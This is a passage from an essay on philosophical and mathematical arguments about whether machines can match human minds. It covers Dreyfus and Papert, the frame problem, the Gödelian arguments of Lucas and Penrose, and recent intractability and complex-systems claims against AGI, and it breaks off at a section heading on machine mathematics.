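Searle assumed that a machine could give good answers and asked whether it understood them, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that programmers could get a machine to give such answers. In the early 1960s he was teaching at MIT, where students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, as Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus*. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother worked as a computer specialist, hired him to assess the new field. RAND released his report as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) despite objections from Newell and Simon.

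Dreyfus complained that philosophers argued about whether a perfect robot would be conscious without asking what computers could do. He asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to do things that children manage, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He thought AI projects tended to begin with a striking success and then stall. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

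### What people do without rules

Dreyfus thought people avoid the difficulties that had stopped these programs, because they process information in three ways that programs can't.

Dreyfus called one of them *fringe consciousness*. A chess player thinking aloud for researchers first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and then worked through what would happen if he pushed a pawn. Dreyfus asked how he had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he can't have consciously checked every piece and every possible defender. If he had checked them unconsciously, it would be odd for him to switch to a slow, conscious method as soon as he found the rook. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board had made one area look promising, though the player never considered them individually. Similarly, the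 front of a familiar house looks thicker than a stage set because we are dimly aware of the rooms behind it.

People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by first ignoring minor details, such as the order of two symbols. But the programmers had decided which details were minor by sorting the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before they wrote the program. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight, and that nobody had suggested how a machine could do it.

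Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were built. Even in context the phrase is inexact, but it is exact enough for the purpose. Dreyfus thought a computer would need a definition that removed all ambiguity.

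### The box in the pen

Dreyfus took his best example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Many languages have different names for a writing pen and a playpen, so a translator has to choose between them. Any reader immediately chooses the playpen. The grammar is the same either way and a dictionary lists both meanings, but readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

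A programmer could add the sizes and a rule that nothing fits inside something smaller than itself. Bar-Hillel expected such fixes to fail on the next example, which would depend on some other fact. He called the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopaedia "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that even if the list were finite, neither a person nor a machine could search it every time a sentence was ambiguous.

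### Endless facts, endless plans and circular meanings

In the last part of his report, Dreyfus argued that these difficulties were not temporary. He described three ways in which programming a computer to handle everyday situations with explicit data would be self-defeating.

The facts that could matter to an everyday decision might be endless. Someone who bets on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, but one that ignored some would sometimes miss what a person would notice.

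Planning might lead to a regress. Before a program can solve a problem, something must select the relevant facts and steps, and if another program does this, it needs the same kind of guidance. Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they start with a vague sense that something is wrong, and often find out what they need only as they deal with it. Brey gives the example of a driver who has locked his keys in the car. He may want the keys, or just a way to get home. Whether a wire hanger in the street is relevant depends on which he decides he wants, and seeing the hanger may help him decide.

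Meanings might also depend on one another in a circle. Words get their meaning partly from context, but context consists of other words. Dreyfus found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is possible, but a programmer defining those conditions will eventually have to refer to which pieces are in danger. A human player makes "danger" only as precise as the next move requires.

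Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Memorising nonsense syllables; replacing words one at a time from a dictionary | Yes |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Everyday language; riddles; recognising distorted patterns | No |
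| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses; draughts; proofs in simple logic | Yes |
| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities | Chess; go; complicated planning problems | Only to a small extent |

He accused AI researchers of placing these areas on a single scale, so that any success seemed to bring them closer to human intelligence. He remarked that by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards the moon.

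### Four assumptions

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus attributed the researchers' optimism to four assumptions. Brey explains them as follows:

- The *biological* assumption is that the brain runs a symbol-processing system, as a computer's hardware runs a program.
- The *psychological* assumption is that people think by applying formal rules to symbols.
- The *epistemological* assumption is that formal rules can express everything people know, whether or not people use such rules themselves.
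- The *ontological* assumption is that the world, as far as we can know it, consists of separate facts that don't depend on one another.

The epistemological assumption matters most for whether machines can match human performance. A programmer who accepts it needn't care how people think. Dreyfus objected that a rule is useless without the ability to tell when it applies. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot", which one rule defines as "at a high temperature" and another as "spicy". The program needs a further rule to choose between them, perhaps that "hot" means spicy when the text is about a spicy dish. But someone may burn her fingers on a hot plate of chilli, so this rule needs exceptions, and the exceptions need rules for when they apply.

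Dreyfus was still making this point in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998). In a children's story, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but her friend warns her that he already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite. A programmer might add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing. The rule fails for marbles, dollar bills and cookies, and these exceptions have their own exceptions, since someone may already have too many marbles. Minsky had once thought common sense would require about 100,000 facts.

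The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tested the epistemological assumption on a large scale. His Cyc project began in 1984 as a ten-year effort to write down the background knowledge that people rely on, including that people normally wear underwear and that unsupported objects fall. It collected over a million such statements. Brey reported in 2001 that they might improve database searches and translation, but that no one still expected Cyc to solve the problem of understanding language. Although this doesn't prove that ten million statements would also fail, Cyc's developers put far more time and labour into the method than had gone into the small programs Dreyfus criticised, and they still hadn't managed to write down the ability people use to read stories about kites.

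### The frame problem

Even a simple event is awkward to describe in rules. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes explained why in their 1969 paper *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, and the difficulty they described became known as the frame problem.

Suppose a robot waiter reasons in formal logic about carrying a plate from the kitchen to a table. It has this rule:

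at(plate, kitchen, s) → at(plate, table, result(carry, s))

Here s is a situation, and result(carry, s) is the situation after the robot carries the plate. The rule says that if the plate was in the kitchen, it is now at the table. It says nothing about the lamp. From this rule alone the robot can't infer that a lamp that was on is still on, because it is logically possible that carrying plates turns off lamps. It needs a second rule:

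on(lamp, s) → on(lamp, result(carry, s))

A robot that reasons from written rules needs a rule for each fact that an action leaves unchanged, such as the door staying open or the tablecloth staying white. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that a system with m actions and n changeable facts might need m × n of these rules. If the robot has 100 possible actions, knows 1,000 facts, and changes ten facts with each action, it needs 1,000 rules for what changes and 99,000 for what stays the same.

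An obvious remedy is a default rule that every fact stays true unless the action changes it under another rule. Logicians have since found compact ways to state this, so the 99,000 extra rules are no longer the main obstacle. But suppose the robot carries the plate out of the kitchen with a hamburger on it. By default, the hamburger stays in the kitchen, because no rule covers it. The programmer can add a rule that whatever is on a plate moves with the plate. This is wrong if the robot tilts the plate, unless the food is sticky, so the rules again need exceptions to exceptions.

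Dennett told a story in 1984 about a robot that makes this kind of mistake. It learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, finds the battery on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out. The robot knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that pulling the wagon will also bring the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still deducing them, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room and does nothing but ignore the thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant.

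The third robot shows why relevance is a harder problem than listing what doesn't change. It saves no time by dismissing consequences if it has to examine each one first. Checking facts individually may also not be enough, since a hot plate and a plastic tray are each harmless until someone puts the plate on the tray. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. A person who picks up a hot plate thinks of the plastic tray and never considers the wallpaper. This is Dreyfus's point about the jockey and the goldenrod, applied to a more ordinary task than betting.

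### Papert's reply

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a furious memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Papert accused Dreyfus of knowing so little about programming that Dreyfus had called programs impossible when a beginner could write them.

Papert named one of his mistakes the "unthinkable fallacy": Dreyfus couldn't think of a procedure for a task, so he concluded that there was none. His circle of meanings was an example. Consider the equations

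x + y = 101
x − y = 99.

The values of x and y depend on each other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define things partly in terms of themselves. The factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition isn't circular because it stops at zero, whose factorial is 1. A program could define danger in chess in a similar way.

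This fully answers the claim that computers cannot handle mutual dependence. It helps less with the box in the pen, where someone would first have to work out what the equations are. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, vision or text. He denied only that Dreyfus had said anything useful about where the difficulty lay.

The other mistake was the "superhuman human fallacy" of expecting a program to do better than most people. Dreyfus objected that a program that ignored some facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but most people at the racetrack don't know about the horse's allergy either. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary person who has the same information, and Papert thought computers already played chess better than beginners. This considerably weakens Dreyfus's first threat, since a machine doesn't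 need to consider infinitely many facts if people don't. It still needs to choose a sensible few, as people usually do.

Papert also thought it unreasonable to draw conclusions about every possible computer from a few small programs on the weak machines of the 1950s. He asked whether a program played chess badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". In his view, intelligence came from a lot of knowledge and ways of using it, so nobody should have expected much from experiments that took less effort than writing a new programming language.

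### Chess

Both sides could check the results in chess. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old beat a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

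Dreyfus was right about what the sentence meant, but his theory did imply a prediction. He had put chess in an area where programs could make only a little progress, and written that "the boundary may be near". Papert argued that if Dreyfus denied that Mac Hack was a significant advance, he was only saying that machines weren't brilliant, which nobody disputed, but if he admitted that it was, his way of locating the boundary was unreliable.

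The supposed boundary between chess and draughts was also a matter of quantity. Papert gave rough averages of 7 legal moves in a draughts position and 30 in chess. A program that looks six moves ahead must consider about 7⁶ = 117,649 sequences in draughts and 30⁶ = 729 million in chess. Faster computers and better ways of discarding bad moves could overcome this difference, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Brey thinks this success was unlikely to spread to medicine or economics, because chess has exact rules and, in practice, a finite number of possible games. Brey thus defends Dreyfus's view of everyday situations but gives up much of what Dreyfus had said about chess.

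### One method or every computer

Dreyfus said that *digital* computers could not produce the full range of intelligent behaviour. Defenders often say that he attacked only the method of writing knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, but his claim covers far more, because a digital computer can follow any program. He did say repeatedly that a machine of some kind could be intelligent, since he thought the brain was one, and he suggested that researchers should eventually build "nondigital automata" that could handle vague, global patterns.

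Dreyfus accepted that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in principle solve the equations that describe it and so reproduce its behaviour. He didn't think this helped AI researchers, because nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest chemical reaction would take far too long. His case against digital computers therefore depended partly on the practical judgement that there was no useful method between handwritten rules and a full simulation of the brain's chemistry.

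Armstrong and colleagues included Dreyfus's 1965 report among the five famous predictions they examined. They judged it remarkably accurate about the AI of its time, often for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity and context. They were more impressed because Dreyfus had no background in AI and contradicted the experts, which gave people in 1965 good reason to doubt him. But they thought he had pushed his conclusions too far, since by 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages well enough to be understood, and win a quiz show full of wordplay. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed these achievements were impossible, but they gave this no weight because the report strongly suggested a limit to progress.

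### What neural networks change

A language model runs on a digital computer and completes every step by exact arithmetic, yet it can discuss toy boxes and hot plates, subjects Dreyfus thought digital computers could not handle. He was wrong about that, but nobody wrote rules for what fits inside a playpen. Engineers wrote a general procedure for adjusting billions of numbers, and the model got whatever common sense it has from examples. This is what we would expect if Dreyfus was right that people can't write down most of what they know.

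A defender of the epistemological assumption could point out that the trained model is a set of formal rules, since its program and parameters specify exactly how it will respond. But those rules are about multiplying and adding numbers. The assumption was that there are rules about things such as pens and kites, and that these rules hold in any context. The model's designers didn't have to find any rules of that kind.

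Dreyfus had drawn a similar distinction. He imagined a solution of electrically charged particles that reproduces the effect of an optical illusion by settling into a pattern. A digital computer could calculate how the particles move, but it would be processing information about the particles, not about the picture. Likewise, the computer running a language model calculates the state of a network. Such networks are an option Dreyfus had overlooked, between writing rules by hand and simulating a brain. Engineers don't need the brain's equations, because they use much simpler units and let training set the connections.

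Neural networks have also done some of what Dreyfus thought only people could do. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players. One network identified promising moves, another evaluated positions, and a search then worked through the consequences. Dreyfus's chess player works in much the same way, first noticing an interesting area and then counting out the possibilities. A language model adjusts its representation of "pen" to the words before it over many steps, so no word needs a final meaning before the others can have one. As Papert had argued, the circle of contexts is therefore no obstacle.

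Dreyfus discussed an earlier generation of neural networks in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his book. He found their basic assumptions compatible with his view of intelligence, since the networks learn skills from experience and don't need explicit rules. But he doubted that they would reach human intelligence, because they would have to generalise from past cases to new ones as people do. In Brey's example, someone who has only eaten apples indoors has to decide whether they are edible outdoors. Nearly anything a person knows might bear on such a question. Brey concludes that a network would need millions of processing units instead of dozens or hundreds, and would have to learn as a child does, by growing up with a body like ours.

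Size turned out to be a smaller obstacle than this suggests, as language models have billions of adjustable connections. It also looks doubtful that a model needs a body, at least for common sense it can pick up from text by people who have bodies. Bar-Hillel's sentence is too famous to be a good test of this, since the explanation is probably in a model's training data. But researchers wrote many similar questions for the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as what is too big if a trophy won't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big". Kocijan, Marcus and others report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that neural networks could answer more than 90% of them by 2019, but they didn't think this showed that the networks had human common sense.

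Dreyfus's worry about relevance has held up better. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and tested models trained to reason step by step, including DeepSeek R1. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers had searched for sentences that would cause mistakes, so a typical irrelevant sentence probably does less harm, and newer models may do better. People also make mistakes when a problem contains information they don't need, and Papert would rightly ask how they do on the same questions. But the models could solve many of these problems without the added sentences, so they had the mathematical ability but couldn't reliably ignore irrelevant information.

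## Mathematical arguments that machines fall short of minds

Dreyfus argued from examples, so every program that handled one of them weakened his case. A mathematical proof that machines can't match minds couldn't be refuted this way, and several people claim to have found one. The best known of these arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's theorems

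A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a formal system for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A computer can check whether a supposed proof follows the system's rules. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

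Gödel's first theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains it, is that any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. Gödel showed how to construct one:

1. Give every formula and every proof in F its own number.
2. Whether y is the number of a proof of formula number x is now a question about numbers, which a calculation can settle. Write this relation as Proof(x, y).
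3. Construct a sentence G(F), with the number g, that is equivalent to ∀y ¬Proof(g, y). In words, no number is the number of a proof of G(F).
4. Suppose that F proves G(F). Some number n is then the number of that proof, and F can confirm by calculation that Proof(g, n). But F has also proved that no number is related to g in this way, so F is inconsistent.
5. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F). That is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

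On a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, F can't disprove G(F) either.

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The reasoning above can be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which it can't.

G(F) is unprovable in F, but another system can prove it, if only by taking it as an axiom. Gödel therefore did not find truths that nobody can prove, though people often think he did.

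### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the first theorem that "minds cannot be explained as machines". A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so we could in principle write them all down as rules and axioms. Whatever arithmetic the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of the corresponding formal system. The argument continues:

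1. Suppose that a consistent formal system F captures my mathematical reasoning.
2. F can't prove its Gödel sentence, G(F).
3. I can see that G(F) is true.
4. So F doesn't capture my reasoning.

Lucas argued that giving the machine G(F) as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that kept adding Gödel sentences forever would do so by some finite rule, and the system that includes this rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which his opponent specifies any machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds something that he can do and the machine can't.

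Unlike Searle's argument, Lucas's puts a limit on what machines can do, though a tiny one. Lucas called the question the machine can't answer "niggling, even trivial", and expected machines to outdo people in most other respects. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out AGI.

Lucas also allowed that engineers might build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own. He would have refused to call it a machine, because by "machine" he meant something we can understand in terms of the operations of its parts. A program on an ordinary computer would still count as a machine, even if it surprised its designers, since each of its steps follows from the one before.

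### Whether my reasoning is consistent

If a person's reasoning is inconsistent, an inconsistent system could capture it. Such a system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not point to that sentence as a truth the system fails to prove. Putnam raised this possibility with Lucas in conversation.

Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, not "set policies". We withdraw them when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. Mathematicians do generally withdraw the contradictions they notice, but their methods may still contain others. Lucas himself mentioned that set theory, as mathematicians first understood it, turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* adds that a person might reason by a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply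 everything, so a hidden inconsistency needn't lead anyone to believe that he lives on Mars.

Machines that correct their own mistakes create a further difficulty for Lucas. He held that such machines, though fallible, would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. But the theorem is about systems whose theorems a program could list. If a program can withdraw its earlier assertions, there may be no way to list exactly the statements it will never withdraw. Lucas therefore can't assume that every self-correcting machine corresponds to a formal system of the right kind.

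Others have objected to treating "my reasoning" as unlimited. David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime, which a machine could store and reproduce, much like Block's table of conversations. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a living person *could* do, including things that person never does.

### Seeing that the sentence is true

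The most common objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to a 1960 paper by Putnam, is that I can't always see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To go further than F and conclude that G(F) itself is true, I would have to know that F is consistent.

This can be very hard, even for a simple system. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. Let F be Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic can confirm a counterexample by calculation, which makes F inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all of F's axioms are true, so F is consistent. Anyone can write down G(F) by following Gödel's method, but knowing whether G(F) is true requires settling Goldbach's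 conjecture.

A system that captured everything a mathematician's brain can do would be far more complicated. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the system's Gödel sentence. Constructing the sentence is mechanical, but the helpers would also have to establish that the system is consistent, and Lucas gave no reason to think they always could.

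Lucas argued that we may assert our *own* consistency. He said that we have to assume it in order to think at all, and that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof from inside the system, not an informal argument from outside. But an assumption we can't do without may still be false. Even if I know that my reasoning is consistent, I may not know that F is consistent, because I may not know that F captures my reasoning. Similarly, someone can know that her own house is safe without knowing that the house at a certain map reference is safe, if she doesn't realise that it is hers.

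C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people can be in a similar position to Lucas's machine. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The rest of us can see that it is true, provided that Lucas is consistent, but it doesn't follow that our minds work differently from his.

### Penrose's version

Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that no system we can know to be *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, captures our mathematical reasoning. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted this but thought it didn't count against AI, because our reasoning may correspond to a sound system that we can't recognise as sound.

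Penrose thought we would be able to recognise F. We could see that its axioms were true, and it would be strange if we relied on rules of inference that we found doubtful. Chalmers objected that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". We could convert the simulation into a system of axioms and rules, but the rules might then be as complicated as the brain. Even if such rules were valid, we couldn't tell by inspecting them.

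The logician Solomon Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer and would have welcomed a good argument against the idea, so his criticism of Penrose carries particular weight. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) lists several technical errors in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorems. Feferman thought Penrose could correct them without changing the argument, but that the argument still gave people who shared its conclusion no further reason to believe it. In his view, we accept G(F) because we already accept that F is sound. We might accept that F is sound because we understand what F is about, or because we have shown that F is consistent if some more trustworthy system is.

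Feferman preferred to argue from how mathematicians work. A machine that generated every possible proof in turn would eventually reach any theorem of its system, but nobody does mathematics this way. Mathematicians use hunches, analogies and insight, and only then check the result step by step. He concluded that actual mathematical thought isn't mechanical. This is good evidence that mathematicians don't work by exhaustive search, but a program can also follow hunches, if a learned estimate of which step looks promising counts as a hunch.

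### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require us to inspect F. Chalmers thought most commentators had missed it, and summarised it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so on this supposition F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F" to F, the larger system F′ is also sound, because the added statement is true.
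3. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove G(F′).
5. But F′ is just F together with "I am F", and I have just reached G(F′) by my own reasoning from that same supposition. So F′ can prove it after all.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

This avoids Benacerraf's objection because I only suppose that I am F and see what follows, without needing to recognise myself in a description of F. Chalmers found none of the earlier arguments' obvious flaws in it.

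He located the problem in the claim that I know I am sound, which he thought leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine. Let B(A) mean that I believe A beyond doubt. Chalmers assumed that:

- if I can establish A, I can also establish B(A);
- I know that I accept the simple logical consequences of my beliefs, so that B(A) and B(A → C) together imply B(C);
- I know that B(A) implies B(B(A)), so that when I believe something, I believe that I believe it;
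- I know that I am consistent, so that ¬B(0 = 1).

By Gödel's method we can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to ¬B(G), or "I don't believe G". We can then reason like this:

1. Suppose I believed G. I would then believe that I believed it. But because G is equivalent to my not believing G, I would also believe that I didn't. I would be inconsistent.
2. I know that I am consistent, so I can conclude that I don't believe G.
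3. That is what G states. I have therefore established G, and so I believe it.
4. By step 1, I am inconsistent.

This reasoning does not involve computers. Chalmers, who got the central idea from Daryl McCullough, concluded that Penrose had rejected the wrong assumption. In Chalmers's view, we may be sound, but we can't know it beyond doubt.

Penrose (1996) replied that a mind can trust itself without contradiction if we limit its beliefs to statements that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is one of these, since it is equivalent to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never stops. Penrose imagined a being that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. The being can privately reflect that it is always right. This leads to no contradiction if the being isn't a computer, because Chalmers's sentence G is then not a statement about a computation,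 and the being doesn't assert it. If the being were a computer, G would be such a statement, so Penrose could again blame the contradiction on the assumption that the mind is a computer.

This is a good reply to Chalmers, since it shows that self-trust alone needn't cause the contradiction. But Penrose simply stipulated that his being is always right, and mathematicians make mistakes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, McDermott pointed out that a false proof of the four-colour theorem stood from 1879 to 1890. Penrose answered that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" beliefs matter. He then needs a way to identify unassailable beliefs without waiting to see which survive.

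The new argument also depends on reasoning about "I am F" and "I am sound", neither of which states that a computation never stops. It therefore needs rules for reasoning about truth and about what a mind can prove, and such rules are prone to paradoxes such as "This sentence is false." Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) supplies such rules in a formal system called DTK and shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Stern's *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* (2018) reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. Stern found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature that he considered pathological. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* interprets the two steps that Koellner rejected as being about arithmetic alone and defends them on that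 reading, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

Gödel had drawn a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no mind could ever solve. Gödel believed the first, because he thought the mind would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he recognised that his theorems didn't rule out the second. Koellner's results support this caution. In DTK, one can prove that at least one of the two possibilities holds, but can't prove or refute either separately.

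Penrose then inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and proposed quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to accept this. Chalmers added that the proposal wouldn't solve the problem of consciousness, since it is no clearer why quantum processes should produce experience than why computation should.

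### Whether learning from data is intractable

Lucas and Penrose discussed machines that prove theorems, but engineers now build AI mainly by training it on examples. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved that such training cannot produce human-like intelligence in a practical amount of time, even with perfect data and whatever the learning method.

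They imagined an engineer who can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, such as a conversation so far, with a behaviour that a person might show in it. From these examples, the engineer's method has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

Pr(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

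The theorem is that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n. Time would grow this way, for example, if a method had to try all 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. With n = 300, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings, far too many for any computer to try.

Van Rooij and colleagues proved this by showing that a fast learner would also solve a problem already known to be hard:

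1. Take a source of examples and ask whether some short program predicts it perfectly or every short program does hardly better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that researchers believe have none.
2. Suppose that there were a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones.
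3. If the program beats chance, a short program can predict the source. If it doesn't, no short program predicts it perfectly, or the method would have found one that beat chance.
4. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so there is presumably no such method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in this proof. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) points out that the introduction is about the distribution of human behaviour, whereas the proof in the appendix lets D be any distribution that a program can sample quickly. If M stands for a fast learning method, the proof supports

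∀M ∃D (M fails on D),

but the conclusion about AI requires

∀M (M fails on the distribution of human behaviour).

Data compression shows how much this matters. No program can make every file smaller without losing information, because there are fewer short files than long ones. But programs easily compress English text, because English is full of patterns. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure, and the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that exploits it.

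Guerzhoy thought the proof would be difficult to repair. Anyone who tried would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it, and account for each learning method being better at finding some patterns than others. He added that he hadn't shown AGI to be achievable.

His objection seems decisive against the claim to have a proof. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it should work equally well for narrower sources of examples, such as people's judgements about which photographs show cats, but machines learned to predict those judgements long ago. Language models also produce human-like replies far more often than chance, which is all the definition requires. Because the theorem is about how difficulty grows, success with conversations of any particular length can't contradict it, but the theorem also doesn't show that conversations of ordinary length are out of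 reach.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. A later essay in the book's defence, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), gives as the reason that mathematics can't adequately model the systems an engineer would have to model. The argument is roughly:

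1. To build AGI, engineers would need an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system, the human brain and body in its surroundings, is a complex system.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can build AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when new kinds of parts and interactions appear in it, the same part behaves differently in different contexts, and the frequencies of past events are a poor guide to the future. A system with many parts need not be complex in this sense. The planets, for example, follow the same few equations year after year. Landgrebe and Smith regard conversation as complex because either speaker can change the subject, the purpose or the meaning of a word at any moment.

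The 2026 essay discusses an objection that computers can do whatever brains do, because brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems. Supporters of this objection cite universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as we like. They also cite the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which states that a universal computer can simulate every physical process.

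These replies are weaker than they seem. An approximation theorem shows that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that anyone could find them from the available data. The principle is a claim about physics rather than a mathematical theorem. Landgrebe and Smith can accept it and still hold, as Dreyfus did, that simulating a brain isn't a practical way to build AI.

It is easier to doubt that engineers need such a model. Suppose a computer starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). An error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion ruins the prediction after about 33 steps. Yet a program with a slightly wrong starting value still has the right overall behaviour, with about a third of its values below 0.25 in the long run. A model can therefore be useless for predicting what one system will do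 and still produce the same kind of behaviour. AGI requires only the same kind of behaviour, because a machine can hold a good conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this example has stable long-run frequencies, which human behaviour lacks, so a machine that learned from the past would fail when people did something new. This is a real difficulty, but people also have only the past to learn from, and they often cope badly with new situations. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something that people do in such situations that no trained machine could.

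### Machine mathematics in 2026

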